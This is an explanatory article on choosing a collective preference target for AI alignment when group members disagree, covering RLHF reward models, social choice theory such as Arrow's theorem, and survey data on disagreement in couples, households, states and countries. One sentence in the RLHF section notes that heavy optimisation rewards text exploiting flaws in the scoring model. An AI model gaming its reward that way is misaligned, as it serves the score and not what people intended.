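# Defining a collective preference target for AI alignment when members of a group disagree

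## What a collective target is and why disagreement makes it a choice

AI alignment is the work of getting artificial intelligence systems to act as people intend. Most methods start with people marking which of a system's behaviours they prefer, and developers then train the system towards those preferences. If the system serves one person, that person can settle what counts as success. But many systems serve a household, a town or a country, whose members often want different things. A collective target is the description of what a group wants that developers train or instruct a system to satisfy. When the members disagree, somebody has to choose how to turn their differing views into one target.

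Alignment researchers often imagine aligning AI with either a single user or all of humanity. A forum post, *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), drew attention to the groups in between, such as a family whose domestic robot serves two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. Some readers replied that the disagreement matters less than it seems, because nearly everyone wants a cancer patient saved, nobody wants an AI that tortures people, and a machine that runs traffic lights can reasonably obey whoever bought it. Their argument is persuasive about catastrophes, but it helps less with everyday disagreements, such as those over bedtimes or what the robot may tell the parents about the teenager.

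### How people's comparisons become a training target

The best-known way to turn judgements into a target is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) developed it for simulated robots and Atari games. The aim was to teach behaviour that people can recognise but can't easily specify or demonstrate, such as a backflip. A contractor watched two clips of a second or two each and picked the better one. A neural network learned to score behaviour in line with those picks, and the robot learned by trial and error to raise its score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the same method to summaries of Reddit posts.

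In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended training with human feedback to general requests, producing the InstructGPT models. They hired about 40 contractors to write example answers, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers to get a starting model. The contractors also ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, and the researchers used them all.

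Next comes the reward model, a scoring function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it, every item has a hidden strength, and a judge's choices are a noisy reflection of those strengths. With scores $r(y)$ and $r(z)$ for two answers, the chance that a judge prefers $y$ is

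$$P(y \succ z) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(z)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}.$$

The probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give each option a 50% chance, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring option 73% and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points predicts the chance that one player beats the other. Fitting adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

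In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Pushed too far, this rewards text that exploits flaws in the scoring, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\big).$$

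Here $x$ is the prompt, $\pi$ is the model in training, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far $\pi$'s probabilities over answers have moved from those of the starting model. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for this drift.

### Where a single shared preference comes in

The score depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on who made the comparison. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that the method therefore treats judges as interchangeable and their conflicting judgments as noisy readings of one common truth.

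That was sensible for backflips, because the contractors all had the same short description of the task, and a person who picked the worse clip had probably made a mistake. Christiano and colleagues wrote of "a human overseer", in the singular, and assumed a 10% chance that the overseer answers at random. The same formula causes trouble when it is applied to questions on which people disagree for reasons rather than by mistake.

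Suppose 60% of comparisons favour answer Y over answer Z. The Bradley–Terry gap that fits this is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. The reward model is the same whether everyone in the group wavers and picks Y six times in ten, or six people in ten always prefer Y and the other four always prefer Z. More careful judging might bring the waverers to agree, but the divided group would still disagree.

Optimisation can then widen the gap. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$. If Y and Z are the only two answers and start out equally likely, a model trained with a penalty weight of 1 answers Y 60% of the time. With a weight of 0.1, it answers Y about 98% of the time, so it rarely gives the answer that four people in ten prefer. The person who set the weight may have been thinking only about text quality.

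It is hard to tell from the training data how much of this happens in practice. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but that rate alone doesn't distinguish mistakes from real differences. To save money, they had only one contractor label most comparisons, so most prompts have no second label to check against.

Pooling preferences into one shared score still seems a decent approximation for requests where most people want much the same thing. Contractors who had contributed nothing to the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. Reward models trained on four-fifths of the contractors predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the people they were trained on. But the contractors who hadn't contributed came from the same hiring platforms as those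 who had, and Ouyang and colleagues asked for more work on prompts where people disagree about the desired behaviour. On those prompts, the fitting procedure works as a kind of election, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) calls a "hidden ballot".

### Five adults and a recording device

In a hypothetical election, five adults who share a home assistant must choose one rule for its recordings. Option A deletes them at once, B keeps them for a day, and C keeps them for a month. Three of the adults rank the options A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A.

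Rankings leave out preference intensity, which is how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Here are two sets of intensities that both fit the rankings.

| | A: delete at once | B: keep for a day | C: keep for a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1, each of the three | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Set 1, each of the two | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Set 2, each of the three | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Set 2, each of the two | 0 | 3 | 1 |

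In set 1, the three would hardly mind a day's storage, while the two strongly want to avoid instant deletion. In set 2, the three strongly want instant deletion, and the two have only mild preferences. If each adult compared A with B once, three out of five would choose A in both sets, so a reward model fitted to those comparisons would be the same in both. The table also assumes that one person's 10 means as much as another's.

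### Four decisions inside one target

Baum (2020) distinguishes three questions that designers must answer before an AI can follow a society's views: whose views count (standing), how to identify them (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). The household has to answer all three, and also decide what happens to the people who don't get their way.

Standing determines who belongs to the reference group, the people whose judgements define success. Five adults live in the house, but the device also records guests and the cleaner. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge how accidental their reference group was. It consisted of contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, along with the researchers who wrote the labelling instructions and the customers whose prompts they used. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*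 (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests selecting a small panel to represent the population, as citizens' assemblies do, or letting people elect representatives. It adds that small children and animals would need somebody to speak for them.

The group must also choose what its members will judge. They can compare answers, as in RLHF, or endorse written principles, which a second model then uses to compare answers. They can also judge outcomes, meaning how life with the system turned out. Members who agree on one of these may disagree on another. All five adults might accept "keep recordings no longer than necessary" and still split three to two over storing them for a day. Outcomes are arguably what people care about most, but they are hard to judge in advance. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked contractors whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question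 because answering it required too much speculation about how people would later use the text.

Then there is the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns separate preferences into one group choice, ranking or score. Reasonable rules can give different answers from the same ballots. Conitzer and colleagues describe 23 voters and three options, here X, Y and Z:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z |
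| 4 | X, Z, Y |
| 9 | Y, Z, X |
| 4 | Z, X, Y |
| 2 | Z, Y, X |

Three voting methods pick three different winners from the same ballots. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, and Z wins with 25 points to Y's 24 and X's 20. Instant runoff eliminates Z, which has the fewest first places, and X then beats Y by 12 votes to 11. In head-to-head votes, majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which forms a cycle. Ranked Pairs breaks the cycle by ignoring the narrowest of the three victories, X over Y, so Y wins.

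Finally, when members of a group disagree, some of them lose out under any single target. Conitzer and colleagues observe that friends who can't agree on a restaurant can split up and eat in two places, and a population might likewise run several AI systems, each with its own target. But this can divide people needlessly, the systems may come into conflict, and it doesn't help a national government that needs one system for everybody. Ouyang and colleagues mention letting groups opt out of harmful processes, and giving more weight to a minority when a text mostly affects that minority. In the household, the losers might get a mute button, or first say over the next rule.

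### What Arrow's theorem rules out

It would be convenient if one aggregation rule were plainly the right one. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of such rules and of the properties they can and cannot have together, and its most famous result is discouraging. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow set out some modest-looking requirements for turning individual rankings into a group ranking. In the standard form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives, they are:

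- Unrestricted domain: the rule copes with any combination of rankings the members might hold.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every member strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Nondictatorship: there is no member whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others think.
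- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two, and never on their views of a third.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. For instance, majority voting on each pair fails the social ordering condition, as the circle among the 23 voters shows.

The theorem rules out a procedure that works from rankings alone and meets all five conditions for every possible group. It doesn't show that group choice is meaningless, or that all rules are equally bad. Majority voting meets the conditions when there are only two options, and also when opinions have enough structure. Suppose the options lie along a line and each person has a favourite point, liking options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting among an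 odd number of such people never produces a cycle. The five adults fit this pattern, with storage time as the line. Majority voting would give them a consistent ranking, so they don't face the problem Arrow found, but they could still object that it ignores how much the losers mind.

Another way out is to give up independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that little has been said in defence of independence as a requirement. The Borda count does without it, but this allows tactical voting, since a voter can make a rival option lose by insincerely ranking it last. RLHF also gives up independence. A reward model gives every answer a number, so its ranking can't contain a cycle, and under idealised conditions that ranking matches the Borda count, as Halpern and colleagues explain.

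A group can also collect more than rankings. If people grade options as good, acceptable or terrible, ordering the options by their median grade meets versions of all five conditions, provided everyone means roughly the same thing by "acceptable". Intensities like those in the table allow other methods, but Amartya Sen showed that measuring each person's intensities is not enough. They must also be comparable between people, and Arrow thought such comparisons made no sense.

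### How the question reached alignment research

The idea that an AI should follow the combined views of society is older than RLHF for language models. Baum criticized it in a paper accepted in 2017, arguing that society has no single aggregate ethical view for a machine to find. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) brought Arrow's theorem into the discussion, along with Prasad's 2018 argument that social choice is a necessary tool for alignment because people disagree about ethics. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues wrote, in a section titled "Who are we aligning to?", that nobody can train a system to fit everyone's preferences at once.

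Conitzer and colleagues turned these scattered remarks into a research programme after a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023. Their central proposal is to make the aggregation step explicit. In one design, a jury replaces the single contractor, and a stated rule merges the jurors' rankings before developers fit a reward model. In another, developers train a model to predict how people with different characteristics would rate an answer, simulate a representative sample of the population, and combine the simulated ratings by a stated formula. Conitzer and colleagues expect systems built this way to be fairer, miss fewer important considerations and win wider acceptance. Their position paper reports no trials of either design and leaves open which aggregation rule to use.

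## How often people who share a household disagree

The five adults with the home assistant and their three-to-two split were hypothetical. If people who live together nearly always wanted the same thing, the choice of aggregation rule would hardly matter for households, and a developer could ask whoever set up the device. No published survey appears to have asked members of the same household separately how a shared AI system should behave. The closest evidence is about politics and values, and most of it comes from couples.

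### Couples and their parties

By far the largest count comes from American voter records. In 31 states most voters register as Democrats, Republicans or independents. Hersh and Ghitza (2018), in *Mixed partisan households and electoral participation in the United States*, searched a national database of these records for married couples. The records don't list marriages, so they looked for a man and a woman with the same address and surname who were no more than 15 years apart in age. If a household contained several such pairs, they took the oldest. This left 18,275,001 couples.

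In 71% of these couples, husband and wife had the same affiliation: both were Republicans in 31%, Democrats in 25% and independents (including members of minor parties) in 15%. Only 9% of couples paired a Democrat with a Republican. The remaining 20% paired a Democrat or Republican with an independent, and these spouses may differ only in how much they care about politics.

Pairing the same men and women at random would produce a match 34% of the time, and a Democrat with a Republican 28% of the time. Marriages between a Democrat and a Republican actually make up 9% of the total, about a third of what chance would produce, but that is still some 1.6 million couples. They also live in neighbourhoods that lean strongly towards one party. They made up 9% of couples in neighbourhoods where Barack Obama took about two-thirds of the vote in 2012, and 10% where he took one-third.

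Guesses about who is married could skew the count, so Hersh and Ghitza repeated it under 32 alternative definitions of a married couple. A looser definition that includes couples with different surnames lowers the share with the same affiliation to 65%, but the share of couples pairing a Democrat with a Republican never changes by more than a percentage point or two under any definition. The count misses every couple in which one partner hasn't registered to vote. If having a spouse who supports the other party discourages people from registering, the true share of mixed couples is higher.

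Surveys show more agreement. In *The Home as a Political Fortress*, Iyengar, Konitzer and Tedin surveyed 559 married couples in 2015 and found that 81.5% shared a party identity, while 5.8% paired a Democrat with a Republican. In a comparable 1965 survey, the figures were 73.2% and 13.0%.

It would be a mistake to average the 29% in one source and the 18.5% in the other, or to read the difference as a change over time, because the sources measured party affiliation differently. Iyengar and colleagues asked people which party they identified with, and counted independents who leaned towards a party as members of it. Hersh and Ghitza used official registration, so someone who always votes Republican but is registered as an independent counts as mismatched with a Republican spouse. The couples in Iyengar and colleagues' survey also had to be recruited by a partner who already belonged to an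 online panel, for a five-dollar reward, which might favour couples who get on well about politics. Iyengar and colleagues checked for this and found that panel members who failed to recruit a relative resembled those who succeeded in everything but gender.

They also analyzed 18.6 million couples in a 2014 voter file. After using primary votes and other clues to assign independents a leaning, they found 80.5% agreement, close to their survey result and well above Hersh and Ghitza's 71%. The treatment of independents probably explains much of that difference, but it may not explain all of it, because Hersh and Ghitza also reclassified independents by their primary votes and reported that their results held up. Either way, somewhere between 6% and 10% of couples are outright opposed, and milder mismatches are more common.

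### How far apart partners are

Partners who vote for the same party can still differ widely in their political views. One may want lower taxes while the other wants less immigration, as Miculka and Imhoff point out in *Dyadic Dynamic in Generalized Political Attitudes* (2026). They gave questionnaires to both partners in two samples of couples, mainly from Germany and the UK. The university sample contained 249 couples recruited through a mailing list, social media and online platforms. The paid sample contained 312 couples recruited through the research platform Prolific. These couples had been together for 12.6 years on average.

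Each person placed themselves on a left–right scale and answered questions on three broader attitudes: social dominance orientation (a preference for hierarchy between groups), right-wing authoritarianism (obedience to authority combined with hostility to people who break traditional norms), and conspiracy mentality (a general readiness to believe in secret plots). Two more scores measured how much people valued concern for others relative to personal success (self-transcendence versus self-enhancement), and novelty relative to tradition and security (openness to change versus conservation).

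Miculka and Imhoff measured similarity with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the fraction of the variation in people's answers that comes from differences between couples. The rest comes from differences between partners. At 1, partners always give identical answers, and at 0 they are no more alike than strangers. In the paid sample, the ICC for self-transcendence versus self-enhancement was .25, so three quarters of the variation was within couples. For political orientation it was .66, which leaves about a third within couples.

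The same number gives the distance between partners. Suppose answers have a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two unrelated people's answers then has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. Partners' answers move together, which removes twice the ICC from that variance and leaves 2(1 − ICC). Taking the square root gives

$$\text{typical gap} = \sqrt{2(1-\mathrm{ICC})}\ \text{standard deviations}.$$

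For strangers this is √2, or about 1.41. The table applies the formula to the paid sample. The last column assumes that answers follow a bell curve and gives the chance that two partners fall on opposite sides of the average, which is arccos(ICC)/π.

| Attitude or value | ICC | Typical gap (standard deviations) | On opposite sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political orientation | .66 | 0.82 | 27% |
| Social dominance orientation | .57 | 0.93 | 31% |
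| Conspiracy mentality | .49 | 1.01 | 34% |
| Right-wing authoritarianism | .47 | 1.03 | 34% |
| Openness to change vs. conservation | .36 | 1.13 | 38% |
| Self-transcendence vs. self-enhancement | .25 | 1.22 | 42% |
| Two strangers | 0 | 1.41 | 50% |

When partners' answers correlate at .66, the gap between them is still 58% as wide as the gap between strangers. At .25, it is 87% as wide. Knowing one partner's answer would help a system only a little in guessing how much the other values personal success.

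ICCs can mislead when comparing groups because they set partners' differences against the spread of the whole sample. Couples in the university sample had lower ICCs, at .49 for political orientation and .33 for social dominance orientation, but they were about as close as couples in the paid sample, where people were more spread out. Multiplying each typical gap by the sample's standard deviation puts partners about 1.7 points apart on the left–right scale in both samples, while strangers were 2.4 points apart in the university sample and 3.0 in the paid one. Partners' gaps in social dominance orientation were also similar, at 1.2 and 1.1 points. For a device that two people share, the distance in points seems more useful because it doesn't depend on how varied the rest of the country is.

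### British households and a new question

Voter files and couples' questionnaires don't cover everyone in a home, but the British survey Understanding Society interviews all members of the households in its sample. *Live Together, Vote Together?* (Carabat, Swales and Curtice, 2017) used the survey's 2016 interviews to study the referendum on leaving the European Union. It found that 79% of couples held the same view on membership, compared with the 51% expected by chance. Parents and children agreed 71% of the time.

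Agreement was higher in the general election a year before the referendum. Among people who voted Conservative or Labour, 89% of couples voted the same way, as did 86% of parents and children. The referendum also had two options, so the number of choices can't explain the difference. Carabat argues that the referendum question was new to voters, so the habits that align a family's politics had affected their views on it less. This matters for AI systems because few families have had long to form a common view on what a home assistant may record, while most have had years to settle on a party.

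These figures describe pairs, and a household of three or more has more pairs that could disagree. When two parents and a grown-up child answer a yes-or-no question, any split leaves one of them against the other two, so exactly two of the three pairs disagree. The chance of a split is therefore half the sum of the pairs' disagreement rates. With Carabat's referendum figures, that is half of 21% + 29% + 29%, or about 40%. With the Conservative and Labour figures, it is about 20%. These estimates assume that the averages for couples and for parents and children apply to families of this kind, but even if the exact numbers differ, a household can split quite often when each pair usually agrees.

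American parents and their adult children usually share a party identity. Iyengar and colleagues surveyed 530 parent-child pairs in which the child was between 18 and 27, and found that 74.2% shared a party identity while 11.3% were on opposite sides. In their voter file of 4.1 million pairs, agreement was 78.6%. Children matched their parents 85.6% of the time when the parents shared a party, but agreement between parent and child fell to 39.4% when the parents differed. Disagreement therefore tends to be concentrated in certain homes, and a developer who designs for the average family will serve those homes badly. Because all the children studied were adults, these figures don't measure the views of toddlers or younger teenagers, who may also live with a domestic robot.

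There is less evidence on attitudes beyond voting, a scarcity that Ndebele, Lynn and colleagues remark on in *Within-household clustering of attitudes and implications for survey sample design* (2026). They used the 2021 British Social Attitudes survey to measure how similarly people in one household answer, because survey designers need to know whether a second interview at the same address adds enough information to justify it. If two housemates gave identical answers, the second interview would add nothing. Two interviews with an ICC of ρ carry as much information as 2/(1 + ρ) interviews with unrelated people. By that formula, interviewing both partners in Miculka and Imhoff's paid sample gave as much information as interviewing 1.6 unrelated people on self-transcendence, and 1.2 on political orientation.

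Ndebele and colleagues found that interviewing two people per household reduces precision somewhat because of this clustering. Interviewing only one also reduces precision, because people in larger households are then less likely to be chosen and the survey has to give their answers extra weight. The two effects roughly offset each other, and the designs differed only modestly in overall efficiency. This is weak evidence about disagreement because the comparison mixes clustering with weighting, but it is consistent with the findings from couples, where a second member's answer is often worth having.

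### From party to the household assistant

Party affiliation is a rough proxy for what people want from a shared AI system at home, and it probably overstates how much they agree. In the 2015 survey, Iyengar and colleagues found an average correlation between spouses of .83 on ten policy issues, such as immigration and abortion, but only .42 on recreational and social preferences. Cosaert and Lu (2026) studied how Dutch couples divide money and time, and found that partners' preferences matched best on paid work and less well on consumption and other uses of time. A home assistant that plans the shopping and the weekend deals mostly with matters on which partners agree less.

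However, surveys exaggerate disagreement because people answer carelessly or change their minds. In June 2026, PPC Land reported on evidence that the political scientists Libby Jenke and Gary King gathered from 59 surveys. Roughly 23% of respondents gave a different answer when asked the identical question twice in the same survey, and better wording barely helped. If two partners held exactly the same view on a yes-or-no question but answered it that inconsistently, their answers would differ about 23% of the time, because comparing them would be like asking one person twice. British couples differed over the European Union only 21% of the time, so people must answer a question like that more consistently. But on an unfamiliar question about an AI system, a good part of the apparent conflict could be noise.

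Miculka and Imhoff asked the same people again six months later, which allows a rough correction for measurement error. The correlation between people's first and second answers shows how reliable the measure is, and dividing the ICC by that correlation estimates how similar partners would look without the error. This gives .75 for political orientation (.66/.88), .30 for self-transcendence (.25/.83) and .44 for openness to change (.36/.81). Some people will really have changed their minds over six months, so the correction probably goes too far. Even so, it leaves 70% of the variation in self-transcendence within couples, so measurement error accounts for some of the disagreement about values but not most of it.

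There is only weak evidence that partners influence each other's views, so a developer has little reason to expect that waiting will settle a household's differences. Among couples who lived apart in 2014 and together in 2016, Iyengar and colleagues found that agreement on party rose only from 64.7% to 67.7%. Miculka and Imhoff found no convergence over two months or six, and long-established couples were no more alike than recent ones, although their samples contained few couples at the very start of a relationship. Political agreement is more likely to come from people choosing partners who share their politics. Few people choose a partner for their views on data retention, so there is less reason to expect partners to agree on it.

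Some couples may agree only because one partner defers to the other. Carabat found that couples were more likely to agree when only one of them worked, and suggested that financial dependence makes agreement more probable. If the dependent partner is deferring, a system that treats their matching answers as two independent votes gives the earner's opinion double weight. Couples who differ also seem to be under little pressure to become more alike, since Miculka and Imhoff found little evidence that similar partners were happier together.

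We have to guess how closely partners' views on a household assistant would match. If those views resemble basic values more than party loyalty, the corrected ICCs imply that two partners would disagree 35% to 40% of the time on a question that splits the public evenly. If nine in ten people want the same rule, even two strangers would disagree only 18% of the time, and plenty of what people want from a machine is surely like that. Disagreement would be more common over contested settings, such as who may listen to a recording or whether parents can read a teenager's conversations.

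Researchers could replace the guess with a measurement fairly easily. The 2025 British Social Attitudes survey invited up to two people aged 16 or over at each address to take part (Carabat, Todd and colleagues, 2026, in *BSA 43*), and a survey of this kind could include a few questions about a shared assistant. Each person would have to answer alone, and some questions would have to appear twice so that researchers could separate real disagreement from noise. It would also help to ask how much each person would mind losing, because even interviewing everyone in the home, as Understanding Society does, would not show whether a two-to-one majority cares more than the person it overrules.

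## How much people in one locality or country disagree

Pollsters have asked about AI directly in states and countries, whereas household members' views on AI have to be inferred from their party and values.

### Opinion on AI across American states

In November and December 2025, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic (2026) published the first results in June 2026 under the name Anthropic Public Record. Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms from AI concerned them and rated how worried they were. Nationally, 64% worried about job losses, and the share ranged from 57% in Mississippi to 71% in Iowa. Nationally, 71% also said the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, and that share ranged from 63% in Hawaii to 81% in the District of Columbia.

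A gap of 14 or 18 points looks large on a map, but it accounts for very little of the disagreement. Give each worried person a score of 1 and everyone else a 0. If a share $p$ of the country is worried, the variance of the scores is $p(1-p)$. The part of it that lies between states is the average squared distance between a state's share, $p_s$, and the national share. No state is more than 7 points from the national figure on job losses, so

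$$\text{share between states} = \frac{\text{average of } (p_s - p)^2}{p(1-p)} \;\le\; \frac{0.07^2}{0.64 \times 0.36} \approx 0.02.$$

At least 98% of the variation is therefore among people who live in the same state. For government involvement, the District of Columbia is furthest from the national figure, at 10 points, so differences between states account for at most 0.10²/(0.71 × 0.29), or about 5%, of the variation. Both calculations overstate the share between states unless every state is as far from the national figure as the most extreme one.

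Two Americans picked at random have a 46% chance (2 × 0.64 × 0.36) of differing on whether they worry about job losses. If they come from the same state, the chance is still at least 45%.

Even these ceilings are probably too high, because sampling error makes states look more different than they are. If opinion were identical in all 50 states and each sample had 1,000 people, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 7 points between the highest and lowest states, half the gap Anthropic reported. Some samples were much smaller, such as Alaska's, which had 232 people, and the margins of error for individual states ranged from 2.6 to 9.1 points.

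Anthropic has an interest in the subject. It sells AI systems and has proposed mandatory safety testing and government power to block dangerous releases, so public support for government involvement helps its case. It did publish some unflattering results, such as the finding that 15% of Americans trust AI companies to decide how the technology develops, but surveys from elsewhere are still useful.

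*Common Ground 2026* (2026), by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, surveyed 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts. Support for a new federal agency to oversee AI was between 75% and 83% in these places, compared with 80% nationally. Support varied most for letting the government audit AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. It ranged from 58% to 77%, compared with 74% nationally. But the survey left out places that one party dominates, where opinion may be more distinctive, and the researchers picked proposals that both parties' supporters had backed in earlier polls.

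In an August 2025 survey of nearly 21,000 people, more people in every state worried about too little AI regulation than about too much, as the Shorenstein Center's *CHIP50 Report #116* (2025) stresses. Northeastern University's *Half of US adults now use AI* instead emphasizes how widely the states varied in the same survey, with Missouri and Washington most concerned about weak oversight and New York and Tennessee most worried about government overreach. These pairings don't follow party lines and have no other obvious explanation. Some of the ranking may be due to chance, since the average state had about 420 respondents.

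The questions in these surveys are also broad, which makes agreement easier. When Anthropic asked about the government's role in eight specific areas, a majority wanted more than a minimal role only in privacy and child safety. "Worried" covered four of the five points on the scale, so it grouped people who were slightly worried with people who were very worried. Anthropic observed that where Americans disagreed, they differed mostly in how strongly they held their views. People in a town who agree that AI needs rules may still disagree about which rules it needs and how much those rules matter.

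### Neighbourhoods and party

Residents of a smaller area might be more alike than residents of a whole state, since people tend to live near others of similar income, age and background. Little local data exists on views about AI, but a great deal exists on party affiliation. Brown and Enos (2021), in *The measurement of partisan sorting for 180 million voters*, used the exact addresses of registered voters to work out who lives near whom. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Democrats and Republicans do live in different worlds* (2021), they found that 98% to 99% of Americans live in areas segregated by party. For the most isolated tenth of Democrats in big, dense cities, only about one in ten encounters near home would be with a Republican.

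An area counts as politically segregated when its mix of parties is uneven, so a segregated area can still have plenty of people from both parties.

In the US states that record party registration, 11% of the variation in whether voters are Democrats or Republicans is between counties, and 18% is between census tracts, which are neighbourhoods averaging about 2,500 voters. These percentages are calculated from figures in Brown, Cantoni and colleagues (2025). *Sources and Extent of Rising Partisan Segregation in the U.S.* followed 143 million voters and measured the Democratic share of each area's Democrats and Republicans. This share had a standard deviation of 0.167 across counties in 2018 and 0.209 across tracts in 2020. Democrats made up about 58% of the two parties' voters overall, so each percentage is the squared standard deviation divided by 0.58 × 0.42.

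| Group and question | Share of variation between groups | Two random people differ | Two people from the same group differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| State: worry about job losses | at most 2% | 46% | at least 45% |
| State: government involvement in AI | at most 5% | 41% | at least 39% |
| County: Democrat or Republican | 11% | 49% | 43% |
| Census tract: Democrat or Republican | 18% | 49% | 40% |

Two voters from the same neighbourhood, each registered with one of the two main parties, will belong to opposite parties about 40% of the time. Voters do sort by residence, but far less than by marriage. In Miculka and Imhoff's paid sample, 66% of the variation in political orientation was between couples rather than within them. *Partisan spatial sorting in the United States* (Kaplan, Spenkuch and Sullivan, 2022) likewise finds, using its own index, that partisans are more clustered by state than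 at any time since the Civil War, but that even among voting precincts, differences between communities tend to be significantly smaller than differences within them.

The average includes some very lopsided places. In 2020, 23% of voters lived in tracts where Democrats made up either more than 87% or less than 33% of the two parties' voters. In a tract at 87%, two of these voters picked at random would belong to opposite parties only about 22% of the time. A developer could treat such a neighbourhood as politically united without being wrong very often, though the Republicans living there might object.

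Party sorting by itself would produce only small differences between neighbourhoods in opinion about AI. In Anthropic's survey, 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans worried about job losses. If neighbourhoods differed only by party, a tract whose Democratic share was one standard deviation (0.209) above average would have about one more worried person per hundred (0.209 × 5 points). For government involvement, where the parties were 11 points apart, it would have about two more supporters per hundred. But neighbourhoods also differ in other ways. People who used AI at work every day were 16 points less worried about job losses than people who never used it, a bigger gap than the one between Iowa and Mississippi. An office district and a retirement town might therefore differ over AI even if they voted the same way.

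Choosing like-minded neighbours doesn't seem to be the main reason for the sorting. If it were, neighbours might also agree on new questions. Brown and colleagues found that people moving house explained only 12% of the change in counties that were becoming more Democratic and 14% in those becoming more Republican. Young voters replacing old ones accounted for most of the change in the first group, and existing voters switching party accounted for most of it in the second. Martin and Webster (2018), in *Does residential sorting explain geographic polarization?*, add that people who do move choose places for non-political features that happen to correlate with party.

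### Values within and between countries

Work values vary more within countries than between them, even though countries have their own schools, laws, languages and religions. *Differences in work values* (2014) analyzed individual answers about the kind of values that the psychologist Geert Hofstede made famous as national traits, and found that about 85% of the variation was within countries.

Measurement error inflates that figure, as it did for couples, because all of it counts as variation within countries. If error made up 25 of every 100 parts of variation, removing it would cut the part within countries from 85 to 60 and leave the 15 between countries unchanged. The true share within countries would then be 80%. Error would have to exceed 70% of all the variation before most of the true variation lay between countries.

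In *Are societal-level values still relevant measures in the twenty-first century businessworld?*, Ralston, Russell and colleagues (2022) used a computer to sort 9,147 businesspeople from 39 societies into ten clusters with similar work values, ignoring where they lived. If each society had its own set of values, most of its people should have been in the same cluster. In 38 of the 39 societies, no cluster contained more than 32% of the society's respondents. Americans were spread over nine clusters, with 8% to 15% in each.

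Austria was the exception, with 85% of its people in a cluster that contained nobody from any other country. I would treat that as a quirk of the Austrian data until somebody replicates it. The method also divides people into ten clusters whether or not ten natural groups exist. Two people from the same country with fairly similar values can land in different clusters, so the test probably makes countries look more mixed than they are.

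*A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) used data on 22 values and attitudes from 86,272 people in 60 countries. It grouped people by country, age, gender, education, income and religion, and compared the groups in pairs. On average, the answers of two groups overlapped by more than 90%. Yemenis trusted science more than Americans did, by about half a standard deviation, but their answers still overlapped by 80%. The largest gap on that question was between India and Libya, whose answers overlapped by only 42%.

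Two countries' answers to a question can overlap completely while half the people in each country disagree with the other half, as happens when both countries are evenly split. For somebody choosing a national target, Hanel and colleagues' result mainly shows that replacing one country's target with another's would often change little.

On some moral questions it would change a lot. The World Values Survey, which supplied Hanel and colleagues' data, repeated its questions in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Over that time, national averages moved apart on 27 of 40 values, most sharply on tolerance and self-expression. The spread of national averages grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 61% on euthanasia. Rich Western countries became more permissive, while averages across Africa and Asia changed little. Most of the widening on these questions happened in the earlier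 rounds of the survey, and the spread has since levelled off.

In the survey's first round in each country, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest round, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did. If we count the two countries equally, the share of variation that lies between them rose from about half a percent to 11%. Even with a gap of 31 points, nearly nine tenths of the variation is among people in the same country.

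Australians and Pakistanis differ more on divorce. On a scale from 0 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable), the Australian average is 0.74 and the Pakistani average is 0.15. People within a country can differ less when their average is near either end of the scale, because the variance can't exceed the average times one minus the average. At least 35% of the variation in answers is therefore due to the difference between the two countries. To follow local opinion, an AI system that gives marriage advice would need different targets in Sydney and Lahore, whereas a system that helps with job applications might be able to use the same target in both.

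People in countries with unusual values tend to agree with each other more. Norway and Sweden are far from the world average on divorce and abortion, and their citizens are relatively united on both. India and South Africa are closer to the average, largely because their citizens' views differ so much. A single national target would therefore represent Norwegians better than Indians.

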